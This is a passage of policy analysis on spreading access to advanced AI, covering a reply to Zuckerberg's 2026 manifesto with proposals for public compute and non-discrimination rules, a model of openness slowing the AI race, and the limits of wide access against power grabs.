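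In a 2026 manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for wide distribution, saying that everyone should be able to direct superintelligence. The law professor Goodman (2026) replied in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that companies such as Meta would still own the machines and decide who could use them. She recommends non-discrimination rules, public compute, and disclosure of how much compute each company has and whom it serves. She also suggests that large data centres reserve some capacity for nonprofits, schools and local governments, much as American cable companies had to set aside channels for public use.

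Openness could also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real developers publish late and keep much of their research private, so most of the incentive to race would remain. Wide release also gives criminals the same tools as everyone else.

Wide use of AI models would be most effective at limiting power over prices and information, because people could choose among many suppliers and adapt the models themselves. It would do less to prevent a coup by a group with much stronger AI. One independent rival at the frontier might be able to stop that group even if a thousand organisations with the previous generation of models could not.
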